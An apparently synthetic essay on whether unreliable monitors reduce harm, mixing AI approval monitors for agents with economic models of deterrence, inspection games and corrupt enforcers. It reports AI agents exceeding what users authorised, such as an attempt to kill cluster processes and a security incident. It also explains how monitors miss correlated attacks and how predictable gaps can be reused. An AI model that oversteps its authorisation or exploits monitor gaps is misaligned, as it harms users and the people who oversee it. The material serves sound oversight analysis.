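# Whether unreliable automated monitors reduce harm compared with no monitoring

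## What is an unreliable monitor, and what would it mean for it to reduce harm?

A monitor is any person, program or AI model that observes actions and can flag, block or punish them. Tax inspectors and spam filters are monitors, and both make mistakes. Companies now use AI models to monitor other AI models, largely because the monitored models act too often for people to check every step.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) studies an AI agent that pays a company's invoices. The agent reads a supplier's e-mail and proposes a payment, and a second model, the monitor, checks the proposal before any money moves. A violation is an action that breaks the rule the monitor enforces. Here the rule is that money goes only to a real supplier, for a real order, in the right amount. The monitor is unreliable if it sometimes approves a fraud or blocks a correct payment. The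 company then has to decide whether it is still better off with the check than without it.

### Detection, false alarms and the base rate

The detection rate, *d*, is the share of violations that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of permitted actions that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor can get a perfect *d* by flagging everything or a perfect *f* by flagging nothing. For this reason, *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models as monitors, reports false alarms and misses (1 − *d*) separately. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all actions that are violations, and it describes the activity rather than the monitor.

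Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 payments, of which 10 are violations, and the monitor has *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Permitted payments | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 508 | about 9,492 | 10,000 |

The monitor catches 8 frauds out of 10. It also flags about 500 correct payments, so only about 1.6% of its flags are right. In general, that share is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the fraction of cases that are violations, *d* is the fraction of violations the monitor flags, and *f* is the fraction of non-violations it flags. When violations are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first.

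People who guess at this share tend to forget *b*, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) examines this problem in software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its hypothetical example is a small network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by two real intrusions. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 records, about two thirds of the alarms are real. With one false alarm per 1,000 records, the share drops to about 2%, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then pay attention to the alarm. Better detection helps little, since raising *d* from 0.7 to 1 at the lower false-alarm rate only increases the share of real alarms from 58% to 66%.

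Still, a monitor whose flags are mostly wrong can be worth having. Reviewing the 508 flagged payments in the table would uncover 8 frauds, while reviewing 508 random payments would uncover an average of 0.5. Whether the 500 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. A second look takes minutes, but an automatic refusal may lose the company a supplier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both rates for a monitor in daily use. Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, and in auto mode a second model checks the agent's riskier commands before they run. In Anthropic's tests, this check missed 17% of 52 real commands that went beyond what the user had authorised, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. The sample of 52 is small, so the true miss rate could be noticeably higher or lower. At the table's base rate, about one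 flag in six would be correct. The check's two stages show the trade-off between the two rates. A fast first stage misses 6.6% of the unauthorised commands but blocks 8.5% of the ordinary ones. A slower second stage rereads what the first flagged and clears most of the false alarms, but it also lets more unauthorised commands through.

### How monitors fail

Both *d* and *f* are averages, and the same average can come from very different kinds of failure.

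The mildest kind of unreliability is random error, where the mistakes don't depend on who is acting or why. If the monitor missed the two frauds in the table by chance, a thief faces the same 80% risk of being caught on each attempt, and has less than a 1% chance of getting three frauds in a row past the monitor.

Corruption is different because the enforcer departs from the rule for its own gain, for example by taking bribes or accusing the innocent. The safeguard is independence of interest, meaning that the monitor gains nothing from the outcome it judges. Experimenters have studied what people do without that safeguard, often with the public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all the players. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping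 the money and sharing what the others contribute. In many versions, an enforcer may then punish those who do not contribute.

*Abuse of power* (Hoeft and Mill, 2024) reports an experiment in which groups of four played a game with a shared pot. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and each token in the pot paid half a token to every member of the group. If all four gave everything, each ended the round with 40 tokens. If one gave nothing while the other three gave everything, that player ended with 50 and the others with 30. One player, picked at random, was the only enforcer for all thirty rounds. An enforcer could therefore profit by forcing the others to contribute while holding back, and more than 80% of enforcers at least once punished someone who had contributed more than the enforcer had. The enforcers had not been selected for greed, though once in thirty rounds is a low threshold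 and the behavior is closer to hypocrisy than theft.

A monitor can also fail for the same reason as the agent it monitors. Suppose an attacker forges a supplier's e-mail and swaps in a different bank account. The agent reads the e-mail and proposes the payment, and the monitor approves it because the account matches the one in the same e-mail. This is a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several checks at once, and adding two more models that read the same e-mail doesn't prevent it. When Zanolini attacked a pool of twelve small models and several leading commercial ones, every attack that reliably got a fraud approved worked through a piece of evidence and fooled only the monitors that read it.

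The monitors in such a pool lack independence of error, meaning that their mistakes are related. This makes an average detection rate misleading. A monitor may catch 8 of 10 assorted frauds but none of the next hundred if the thief has learned which trick worked and repeats it.

### How monitors help

A monitor can prevent harm by deterring an actor from attempting a violation, provided the actor expects the likely penalty to outweigh the gain. Deterred violations don't appear in the monitor's records. Without the monitor, people in the company might have attempted 30 frauds rather than the 10 in the table, in which case the table badly understates the monitor's value. They might equally have attempted the same 10.

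In interception, the monitor's flag stops an attempted violation or limits the damage. This doesn't require the actor to fear the monitor, so it also works on honest mistakes. Such mistakes matter a good deal with AI agents. The cases in Anthropic's incident log come from a model that took more initiative than its user wanted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one where the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster. The commands would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors, but the monitor flagged them before they ran.

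Other monitors read the record only after the action has happened. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how AI companies do this with the agents they use in-house. A model reads transcripts of the agents' work and flags suspicious ones, and human reviewers decide how to respond. By then, people can at best correct the problem, for example by recovering a payment, revoking a leaked password or retraining the model. Some harm cannot be repaired, and much of the rest grows with delay, so GovAI wants companies to publish the time between an attack and its detection.

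Correction also depends on steps other than the monitor's verdict. If the monitor sees 90% of the activity, flags 80% of the violations in it, and half of those flags pass later filters and reach a person, then people learn of 36% of violations. The share of flags that reach a person can be very small. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and staff review about 50 of them, or one in two thousand, often after other AI agents have made a first pass. That may be sensible if the first pass discards only false alarms. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does, because Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag staged attacks but, as GovAI points out, not how often those attacks reach human review.

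The first step can fail as well. During cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, internal OpenAI models caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that they did not run on the evaluations involved. Their detection rate for those actions was therefore zero, regardless of how good the monitors were.

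### Fewer violations and less harm

How much harm a monitor prevents depends on the size of the violations it stops as well as their number. Suppose a monitor catches 8 frauds worth $50 each and misses 2 forged invoices for $100,000 each. It has stopped 80% of the violations but only about 0.2% of the losses.

The rule may also be bad, in which case better enforcement makes things worse. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, changed the public goods game so that contributing was wasteful, with each unit paid into the pot returning only 0.8 units to the group as a whole. Players without the power to punish soon gave up contributing and averaged 0.7 units a round, while players who could punish one another averaged 3.4. Punishment left the groups that used it poorer, but it would look like a success if measured only by compliance.

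A monitor can also do harm itself, through false alarms, running costs and any abuse of its position. It can also cause displacement, where violations move to a place, time or form that the monitor does not detect. For example, a thief who learns that the company checks invoices may switch to payroll fraud, so that invoice fraud falls but total losses do not. A monitor's net benefit is the harm it prevents minus the harm and cost it causes, and this can be negative even if the monitor catches most of what it looks for.

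Few developers measure both how many dangerous commands a monitor stops and how much serious harm occurs, so Anthropic's 2026 figures are useful despite the company's interest in the result. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the automated check did, but serious harm was less than three times as common in the flagged sessions with manual approval. The harm comparison is weaker evidence because a model graded the harm and users had chosen their own mode, but it is closer to what users care about.

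### Compared with what?

Whether a monitor reduces harm depends on what it is compared with. Here, the comparison is with the no-monitoring baseline, which is the harm that would occur if the same actions went ahead without a monitor. In the payments example, all 10 frauds would go through without the monitor, compared with 2 with it.

A monitor can look good simply because the baseline is bad. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when an automated reviewer checked its actions. Against the latest Claude models the success rate was 0.09% with no reviewer and zero with one. The OpenAI reviewer let far more attacks through, and it also prevented far more, because there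 was more to prevent. (A competitor paid for this test, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.)

Studies that leave out the unmonitored condition can mislead. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) included one. One player received $20 and could keep it or split it with a second player, and in some conditions a third player, the enforcer, could punish the first by taking money away. People shared no more when they faced an unpaid enforcer than when they faced none, and they shared even less when the enforcer earned a bonus for punishing. If the study had compared only paid and unpaid enforcers, the unpaid ones would have looked effective.

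Critics often compare a monitor with a better one, but the better one has to be a monitor that somebody would actually run. Anthropic says its own monitor, with a 17% miss rate, is a substantial improvement for users who had switched all checks off and arguably a step back for users who review every command with care. That is fair, but careful reviewers may be rarer than people suppose. The paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, though they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose.

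The last alternative is not to carry out the activity at all, which matters because a monitor can be the reason an activity goes ahead. A company that would never let an unchecked agent pay its invoices may agree once there is a check. The check removes 80% of the frauds that would occur if the agent made the same payments unmonitored, but adopting the agent with the check still adds 2 frauds for every 10,000 payments, less whatever fraud and error the human clerks used to let through. A milder form of the problem arises when a monitor leads a company to expand an activity it already runs. If the monitor prevents 80% of the harm per action, total harm still rises once the company runs more than five times as many actions as it would have run without the monitor.

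## Does a monitor that makes mistakes still deter?

Deterred violations leave no record, so economists study them by modelling a would-be violator's choice. Most of this work builds on *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break a rule when doing so is worth more to them than the best other use of their time and money, so he needed no special theory of criminal character.

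### A monitor that only misses

Here *b* stands for the gain from a violation rather than for the base rate, and *s* is the sanction, meaning the loss from punishment, expressed in money. The monitor detects a violation with probability *d*, and every detection leads to punishment. The violator gains *b* for certain and loses *s* with probability *d*, so a violation is worth *b* − *ds* on average. Someone who cares only about the average will break the rule when *b* is greater than *ds*.

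On this account, a monitor can miss most violations and still deter. If it catches 40% of violations and the sanction is $100, the expected sanction is $40, so nobody who would gain less than that has a reason to commit one.

Becker also showed why a low detection rate can seem economical. Catching people takes police and courts, whereas a higher fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. A 50% chance of losing $60 and a 1% chance of losing $3,000 both cost an offender $30 on average, but the 1% chance takes far less policing. If offenders care only about their average loss, society minimises its total loss by pushing detection close to zero and raising the fine to compensate. Becker thought this helped explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of conviction.

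Whether harsher penalties can make up for less detection depends on how offenders feel about risk. A 1% increase in the sanction deters people who dislike risk more than a 1% increase in the chance of detection does, and the reverse is true for people who enjoy risk. Judges have long believed that certainty matters more than severity, and early statistical studies of seven serious crimes across American states, which Becker cites, usually found the same. He concluded that offenders tend to like risk, in which case raising the penalty by the same proportion won't fully make up for a fall in detection. The data may have other explanations, such as offenders knowing their chances of being caught better than they know the penalties.

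The model in Becker's essay allows for the state missing offenders but not for it punishing innocent people. In a later lecture, Becker said that the state should also consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people, and doing so changes the calculation considerably.

### Adding false alarms

Suppose the monitor also flags a share *f* of the people who comply, and they suffer the same sanction as violators. Each person then compares two averages:

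- Violating brings a gain of *b* and a loss of *s* with probability *d*, which comes to *b* − *ds*.
- Complying brings no gain and a loss of *s* with probability *f*, which comes to −*fs*.

Violating is the better choice when *b* − *ds* > −*fs*, which simplifies to *b* > (*d* − *f*)*s*. The monitor therefore deters every violation whose gain is below (*d* − *f*)*s*. An increase in the false-alarm rate weakens deterrence as much as an equal increase in the miss rate.

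Punishing innocent people weakens deterrence because complying no longer keeps people safe from punishment. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, give an example in which offenders pay $1,000 on average and innocent people pay $200, so committing the offence adds only $800 to what a person can expect to pay. In their example, corrupt officers frame innocent people or threaten to, but the calculation is the same for a would-be offender when innocent people are punished by mistake. Polinsky and Shavell credit the economist Ivan Png with making the point in 1986 about courts that punish people by mistake.

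If 100 people have gains from a violation spread evenly between $0 and $100, all of them violate when there is no monitor. A monitor that punishes 40% of violators (*d* = 0.4) and 10% of people who comply (*f* = 0.1), with a sanction of $100, deters anyone who would gain less than (0.4 − 0.1) × $100 = $30. So 30 people comply and 70 violate. The monitor punishes 28 of the violators and wrongly punishes 3 of the people who complied. Without the false alarms, 40 people would have complied.

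The same sum for several monitors, with the sanction still at $100, gives the following.

| Monitor | Violators | Violators punished | Innocent people punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| *d* = 0.4, *f* = 0 | 60 | 24 | 0 |
| *d* = 0.4, *f* = 0.1 | 70 | 28 | 3 |
| *d* = 0.4, *f* = 0.2 | 80 | 32 | 4 |
| *d* = 0.4, *f* = 0.3 | 90 | 36 | 3 |
| *d* = 0.4, *f* = 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.5 | 70 | 56 | 15 |

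The monitor in the last row has twice the detection rate of the one with *d* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.1, but it deters exactly as many people and punishes five times as many innocent ones. A count of wrongful punishments is a poor guide to accuracy. In the rows above the last one, the count falls as *f* rises from 0.2 to 0.4, but only because fewer people still comply.

When *d* equals *f*, the monitor deters nobody, because a person's conduct has no effect on the risk of punishment. (*d* − *f*)*s* is then zero however large the sanction. Such a monitor can still intercept some violations, but it also stops legitimate actions at the same rate.

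When *d* is below *f*, the monitor encourages violations. With *d* = 0.2, *f* = 0.4 and a sanction of $100, people would break the rule even if it cost them up to $20, because doing so lowers their expected sanction from $40 to $20. Polinsky and Shavell rule this case out as unrealistic. It probably is for a police force, but it is easier to imagine with software. A fraudster who has studied an invoice monitor sends tidy documents, while honest suppliers send invoices with typing errors and odd totals. If the monitor's developers trained it on clumsy forgeries, it could well flag the honest suppliers more often.

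The condition does not depend on the base rate. In the earlier payments agent example, with *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, fewer than 2% of the monitor's flags were correct. A would-be thief still compares an 80% risk of sanction for stealing with a 5% risk for not stealing, so a $100 sanction would deter any theft worth less than $75. Low precision affects deterrence only indirectly, for instance if staff get so many false alarms that they stop acting on flags. Detection then no longer leads to a sanction, and the thief's real risk is much lower than 80%.

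The condition also assumes that people know *d* and *f*. Deterrence depends on what people believe about the monitor, so a poor monitor may deter them for a while if they believe it works well, and even a good monitor won't deter anyone who hasn't heard of it.

### Driving people out of lawful activity

People can also escape a monitor that punishes the innocent by giving up the activity. For example, a supplier might earn *v* from honest business with a company and be able to gain a further *b* by cheating. Staying away is worth nothing, honest business is worth *v* − *fs*, and cheating is worth *v* + *b* − *ds*. The choice between honesty and cheating still depends on (*d* − *f*)*s*, but honest business is now worthwhile only if *v* is greater than *fs*.

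With *d* = 0.4, *f* = 0.1 and a sanction of $100, an honest supplier's expected loss from wrongful sanctions, *fs*, is $10. A supplier that would earn $8 honestly and has no opportunity to cheat therefore takes its business elsewhere. A second supplier with the same $8 of honest profit and a $45 opportunity to cheat stays, because it expects to make $8 + $45 − $40 = $13. Figures on violations or wrongful punishments would not show that the monitor had driven away the honest supplier, since a supplier that has left can't contribute to either.

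*Let the Punishment Fit the Crime*, by Chakraborty and McAfee, summarises Png's remedy as a penalty combined with a subsidy. Suppose a violation does $60 of harm, so that ideally each violator would lose $60 on average and each complier nothing. With the same monitor, a $200 sanction creates the right gap, since (0.4 − 0.1) × $200 = $60, but it also costs each complier $20 on average. Paying $20 to everyone who takes part cancels that cost, so on average compliers break even and violators lose $80 − $20 = $60.

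Chakraborty and McAfee prove that, for people who care only about their average payoff, such a scheme exists (at least approximately) whenever the monitor's signal can distinguish all the patterns of conduct that the ideal penalty treats differently. With two possible actions and a monitor that either flags or doesn't, this requires only that *d* and *f* differ. Even a monitor with *d* = 0.11 and *f* = 0.10 would work, given a sanction of $6,000 and a subsidy of $600. The result is mathematically correct and about the most optimistic in the literature, but using it as policy in this example would require every honest supplier to accept a one in ten chance of losing $6,000, and few people are that indifferent to risk.

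Their condition is harder to meet when a person has more than two options. Suppose the monitor flags 10% of honest invoices, 20% of small frauds and 40% of large ones. Compared with an honest invoice, a small fraud raises the chance of a flag by 10 percentage points and a large one raises it by 30. With a fixed sanction for every flag, a large fraud therefore adds three times as much to the expected penalty as a small one. If a large fraud does fifty times the harm, no choice of sanction and subsidy gets both incentives right. The monitor would need to report more than a flag, such as an estimate of the amount at stake.

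### Can a harsher penalty make up for a weak monitor?

Becker's combination of a low detection rate and a high sanction looks much worse when the monitor raises false alarms. The table gives the sanction needed, as the detection rate falls, to deter every violation that would gain the offender less than $30.

| Detection rate | Sanction needed if *f* = 0 | Sanction needed if *f* = 0.1 | Average loss to each complier if *f* = 0.1 |
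|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | $75 | $100 | $10 |
| 0.20 | $150 | $300 | $30 |
| 0.15 | $200 | $600 | $60 |
| 0.11 | $273 | $3,000 | $300 |

Without false alarms, the required sanction rises in inverse proportion to the detection rate *d* and stays finite as long as the monitor catches anything. With false alarms, it grows without limit as *d* falls toward the false-alarm rate *f*, and innocent people bear a growing share of the burden. At *d* = 0.11, deterring a $30 fraud means that a complier loses $300 on average, and most people would have left the activity long before that point.

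Sanctions also have practical limits. A fine can't exceed what the offender owns, so Polinsky and Shavell cap the fine in their model at the offender's wealth. If a supplier has only $300 to lose and *f* is 0.1, no sanction will deter a $30 fraud once the detection rate is below 0.2. Becker mentions that judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. Raising the sanction then lowers the chance that it will be applied, and at some point the expected sanction starts to fall.

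Requiring several flags before punishing anyone can achieve more than a harsher penalty if the monitor checks the same person many times. Suppose a company checks ten invoices from each supplier and punishes only suppliers with three or more flags. If the errors are independent, an honest supplier with a 10% risk of a flag on each invoice has a 7% risk of punishment. A supplier who cheats every time, with a 40% risk on each invoice, has an 83% risk. The gap between them grows from 30 percentage points for a single invoice to 76 for ten, with the same penalty.

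This rule deters habitual fraud well, but it does little to deter occasional cheating or a single large fraud. Someone who cheats on one invoice in ten faces a 12% risk, only 5 points more than an honest supplier. The rule also relies on errors being random from one invoice to the next, because an honest supplier whose invoices always look odd will collect three flags quickly.

### When the enforcer chooses how often to look

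The risk of detection, treated as fixed so far, depends in practice on how often somebody decides to use the monitor. That decision depends in turn on how many violations there are to find. Economists study this problem with the inspection game.

An enforcer can inspect an action, but inspecting lowers the enforcer's payoff by *c*. If the action is a violation, the inspection catches it with probability *d*, and the catch is worth *g* to the enforcer. The other player gains *b* from a violation and loses *s* if caught. For now, we assume there are no false alarms.

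Neither player can settle on doing the same thing every time. If the enforcer always inspected, nobody would violate and the inspections would waste money, but if it never inspected, everybody would violate and inspecting would become worthwhile again. In the game's only equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, both choose at random between their two options. Each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between those options, because a player who strictly preferred one would always choose it.

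- The enforcer is indifferent when the average value of an inspection equals its cost. With a violation rate of *x*, this means *xdg* = *c*, so the violation rate is *c*/(*dg*).
- The would-be violator is indifferent when the gain equals the average loss. With an inspection rate of *q*, this means *b* = *qds*, so the inspection rate is *b*/(*ds*).

Suppose an inspection costs $1, a catch is worth $10 to the enforcer, a violation is worth $20 to the violator, and the sanction is $100.

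| Detection rate per inspection | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 100% |

With no monitor, every action would be a violation, and even a monitor that misses three in four violations cuts them by more than half. Halving the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles violations, even though the enforcer inspects twice as often and the violator's overall risk of punishment stays at 20%. Violations rise because each inspection is less likely to catch one, so the enforcer will keep inspecting only if there are more to find.

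Below a detection rate of 0.2, even constant inspection deters nobody, because the average loss from a violation is then less than $20. The share of actions that are violations jumps from about half just above 0.2 to all of them just below it. A small loss of accuracy that did little damage at 0.8 can therefore end deterrence near 0.2. Under constant inspection the monitor still intercepts up to 20% of violations, but below 0.1 an inspection costs more than it is worth, so the enforcer stops inspecting.

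False alarms raise the threshold for *d*, because *d* − *f* must now exceed 0.2. With *d* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.1, the enforcer must inspect 67% of the time instead of 50% to keep the would-be violator indifferent. Violations stay at 25% as long as wrongful accusations cost the enforcer nothing. If each one costs the enforcer $10, perhaps in complaints and lost suppliers, inspecting becomes less attractive and the violation rate rises to 40%. An inaccurate monitor therefore leads to more violations when the enforcer cares about wrongful accusations.

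### Why harsher penalties may change only the inspections

The formula for the violation rate does not include the sanction *s*. In the example with *d* = 0.8, doubling the sanction to $200 leaves the violation rate at 12.5% and lowers the inspection rate from 25% to 12.5%. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) made this result central to his criticism of Becker's approach.

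Tsebelis argues that a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat police behavior as given, the way someone without an umbrella can treat the chance of rain when deciding whether to go out. The police respond to how many people speed, while the weather doesn't depend on who stays at home. He calls confusing these two kinds of decision the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as though he were alone until he found a footprint.

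In his model, drivers first respond to a harsher penalty by slowing down. The police then find fewer offenders and turn to other work. Drivers notice and speed up again, until violations return to their old number with less policing. Rewarding the law-abiding has the same effect, since it also changes only the drivers' payoffs. Changing how often drivers speed requires changing the payoffs of the police. In the terms used here, that means cheaper inspections, a higher value for each catch, or a more accurate monitor.

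Tsebelis argues that this conclusion doesn't require unrealistically clever players. The same equilibrium can emerge if both sides gradually shift towards whatever has worked better recently, and it holds approximately if each is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs.

A more serious limit is that harsher penalties fail to reduce violations only if the enforcer is inspecting less than it could. If it already inspects everything, a harsher penalty can still reduce them. In the earlier example, people's gains are spread evenly from $0 to $100, *d* = 0.8 and the sanction is $100. Constant inspection deters everyone who would gain less than $80, so 20% of people still violate. The enforcer would inspect less only if violations fell below 12.5%, so it keeps inspecting everything. Raising the sanction therefore reduces violations until they reach 12.5% and the enforcer begins to inspect less.

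### Committing in advance

In Tsebelis's model, the enforcer decides each time whether inspecting is worthwhile, whereas in Becker's, the enforcer sets a policy first and offenders respond to it. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, describe the same split in the wider literature. In work that follows Becker, the enforcer commits to a policy first, while in inspection games both sides choose at the same time.

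In the worked example, commitment eliminates violations with almost no increase in inspections. With *d* = 0.8, an enforcer who decides afresh inspects 25% of actions and faces a violation rate of 12.5%. If the enforcer can commit to inspecting 26%, the expected penalty for a violation is 0.26 × 0.8 × $100 = $20.80, which exceeds the $20 gain, so violations fall to zero. Harsher penalties also become useful again, since doubling the sanction halves the number of inspections required.

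The promise is hard to keep. Once nobody violates, each inspection still costs $1 but finds nothing, and a manager will be tempted to cut a monitor that hasn't caught anybody for a year. If people expect that, the promise doesn't deter them in the first place. Repetition may help, because an enforcer who expects to deal with the same people for years has a reputation to protect. In *Crime and Punishment*, a 1990 exchange between Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, Bianco objected that Tsebelis should have modelled a repeated game rather than a single encounter.

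A very inaccurate monitor fails to deter even if the enforcer has promised to inspect everything and everyone believes the promise. In the example, this happens when the detection rate is below 0.2.

Commitment is not always the best policy. Leshem and Tabbach study violations that vary in size, such as oil spills, where catching the offender also repairs some of the harm. The enforcer can commit to one level of investigation for every spill, or it can wait and investigate large spills harder. Waiting also deters, because a polluter who expects it will keep the spill small to avoid attention. Both policies leave the enforcer better off than if the two sides chose at the same time. Waiting is better when sanctions are low, because a promise to investigate then does little to deter. Commitment is better when the cost of additional detection rises slowly, because the enforcer can then afford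 to promise a lot of it.

The person who makes the promise often isn't the one who inspects. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) examines an authority that hires an inspector and can see only how many offenders the inspector catches. A simple example shows the problem. There are 100 people whose gains from violating are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and the sanction is $100. An inspector who detects 20% of violations faces 80 violators and catches 16. One who detects 80% faces 20 violators and also catches 16, so the authority sees the same number in both cases.

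If detection takes effort, an inspector who earns a reward for each catch will choose the 20% detection rate. Catches peak at 25, when the inspector detects half of the violations, and no payment based on catches can induce more effort than that. At least 50 people will therefore commit violations, however large the authority's budget. A harsher sanction doesn't help here either, because raising it from $80 to $100 reduces the highest detection rate the authority can induce from 62.5% to 50%, which leaves the number of violators unchanged. Buechel and Muehlheusser show that with other distributions of gains, a harsher sanction can increase the number of violators.

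Inspectors who strongly want to reduce violations may work hard without any reward, and paying them for each catch can backfire by giving them a reason to let some violations happen.

### Does automation make commitment cheap?

None of these models is about software, but they suggest what effects it might have. The simplest is to make inspections cheaper. If a program can check an action for one cent instead of $1, the violation rate in the inspection game falls from 12.5% to 0.125%, even without any commitment, because cheaper inspections are worthwhile when violations are much rarer.

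Software also makes the promise easier to keep. A human inspector has to keep deciding to inspect, while a program that checks every action keeps running until somebody switches it off. Leshem and Tabbach assume that an enforcer can commit only to the same level of investigation for every violation, partly because it is hard to write an employment contract that depends on how bad each violation is. A program can check everything lightly and large payments more thoroughly, so committing to a policy means giving up less flexibility. The authority in Buechel and Muehlheusser's model could also submit fake violations to the program and measure the detection rate instead of guessing it from the number of catches.

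The savings are smaller if a person has to confirm each flag before anyone is punished. Suppose the program reads every action for free, with *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, and a human review of each flag costs $1. With a catch still worth $10, reviewing pays only if at least one flag in ten is correct. Violations therefore settle at about 0.7%, the rate at which flags reach that accuracy. This is far below 12.5%, but it depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If *f* doubles to 0.1, the violation rate roughly doubles too, even though the reviewers never punish an innocent person. In this arrangement, the operator has to commit to paying people to keep reading flags that are mostly wrong. Human review can become very sparse, as at Anthropic, where staff review about one in two thousand of the transcripts that its monitors flag.

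People also decide what a monitoring program covers, and they can reverse or neglect that decision. For example, OpenAI had monitors that did not run on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident. To be deterred, potential violators have to believe that the monitor is running on the particular thing they plan to do, and a general policy of monitoring doesn't establish that.

The last problem is that a program's mistakes can be predictable. In the inspection game, uncertainty about when the enforcer will look deters the violator. A program that looks every time removes that uncertainty. If it also misses the same kind of fraud every time, a thief who has discovered that kind can commit it without risk, whatever the average detection rate. Committing to a fixed program gives thieves time to find the gap and lets them rely on it remaining. An enforcer can restore some of the uncertainty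 by sending a random sample of approved actions to a different check that doesn't share the gap.

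## Does an enforcer who takes bribes still deter?

An inaccurate monitor misses a violation, while a corrupt enforcer sees it and takes a bribe to keep quiet. Neither case leads to a sanction, so the two can look identical in the records, but the violator who bribes the enforcer has still paid something.

In the earlier example, 100 people have gains from violating spread evenly between $0 and $100, and honest enforcers who catch 40% of violators and fine them $100 deter everyone who would gain less than $40. If every enforcer instead takes a bribe of half the fine, a violator expects to lose 0.4 × $50 = $20, so anyone who would gain less than $20 still complies. If only half of the enforcers take bribes, and violators can't choose which enforcer they meet, getting caught costs $75 on average and the threshold is $30.

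| Enforcers | Average cost of getting caught | Gains deterred | Violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | None | 100 |
| All take $50 | $50 | Below $20 | 80 |
| Half take $50 | $75 | Below $30 | 70 |
| All honest | $100 | Below $40 | 60 |

How much a corrupt enforcer deters depends on the size of the bribe. The enforcer gains from any bribe above zero and the violator gains from any bribe below $100, so they would agree on $50 if they bargained as equals. An enforcer who settles for $5 deters only people who would gain less than $2. If violators can pick their enforcer, they will avoid the honest half, who then add no deterrence.

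Bribery damages interception more than deterrence. A bribed enforcer lets through a fraudulent payment that an honest one could have spotted and stopped before the money moved. If most of a monitor's value comes from stopping violations rather than discouraging them, a bribe-taker may be worth very little.

### Extortion from people who did nothing wrong

An enforcer who can take bribes from the guilty can also threaten to report the innocent. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish framing, where the enforcer reports an innocent person for an offence, from extortion, where the enforcer takes money not to do so. A report would cost an innocent person $100, just as it would a real offender, so an innocent person who believes the threat should agree to pay the same $50.

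Suppose all enforcers are corrupt and extract $50 from 30% of the people they have not caught, and that nobody pays twice. The enforcers don't know which of these people broke the rule, so undetected violators face the same risk of extortion as people who followed it.

- Of the violators, 40% pay because an enforcer caught them. Another 18% (30% of the remaining 60%) pay because of extortion. The average loss is 0.58 × $50 = $29.
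- Of the people who comply, 30% pay. The average loss is $15.

Breaking the rule adds $14 to what a person can expect to pay, so the threshold falls from $20 to $14. The threshold keeps falling as extortion spreads, but reaches zero only when enforcers extract money from everybody and the innocent pay as often as the guilty.

Polinsky and Shavell reach the same threshold from different assumptions. In their model, θ is an innocent person's risk of extortion divided by an offender's risk of detection, and λ is the share of the fine that the enforcer can extract. The threshold is (1 − θ)*d*λ*s. With θ = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, this is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 × $100 = $14. However, an innocent person's risk is now only 0.3 × 40% = 12%, so people who comply lose $6 on average instead of $15. Violators who escape detection pay nothing.

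Deterrence is weaker in a third version, where enforcers can aim their threats only at people who have complied. If they reached 30% of those people, the threshold would be $20 − $15 = $5. At 40% it would fall to zero, as the (*d* − *f*)*s* condition implies.

### Is wholly corrupt enforcement better than none?

Polinsky and Shavell also work through an example in which the state chooses how much to spend on detection. An act does $1,500 of harm, and people's gains from it are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000. The fine is $10,000, the most offenders can pay. Corrupt enforcers extract 70% of it, and an innocent person's risk is 30% of an offender's. Catching a share *p* of offenders costs $10,000 × *p*² per person in the population.

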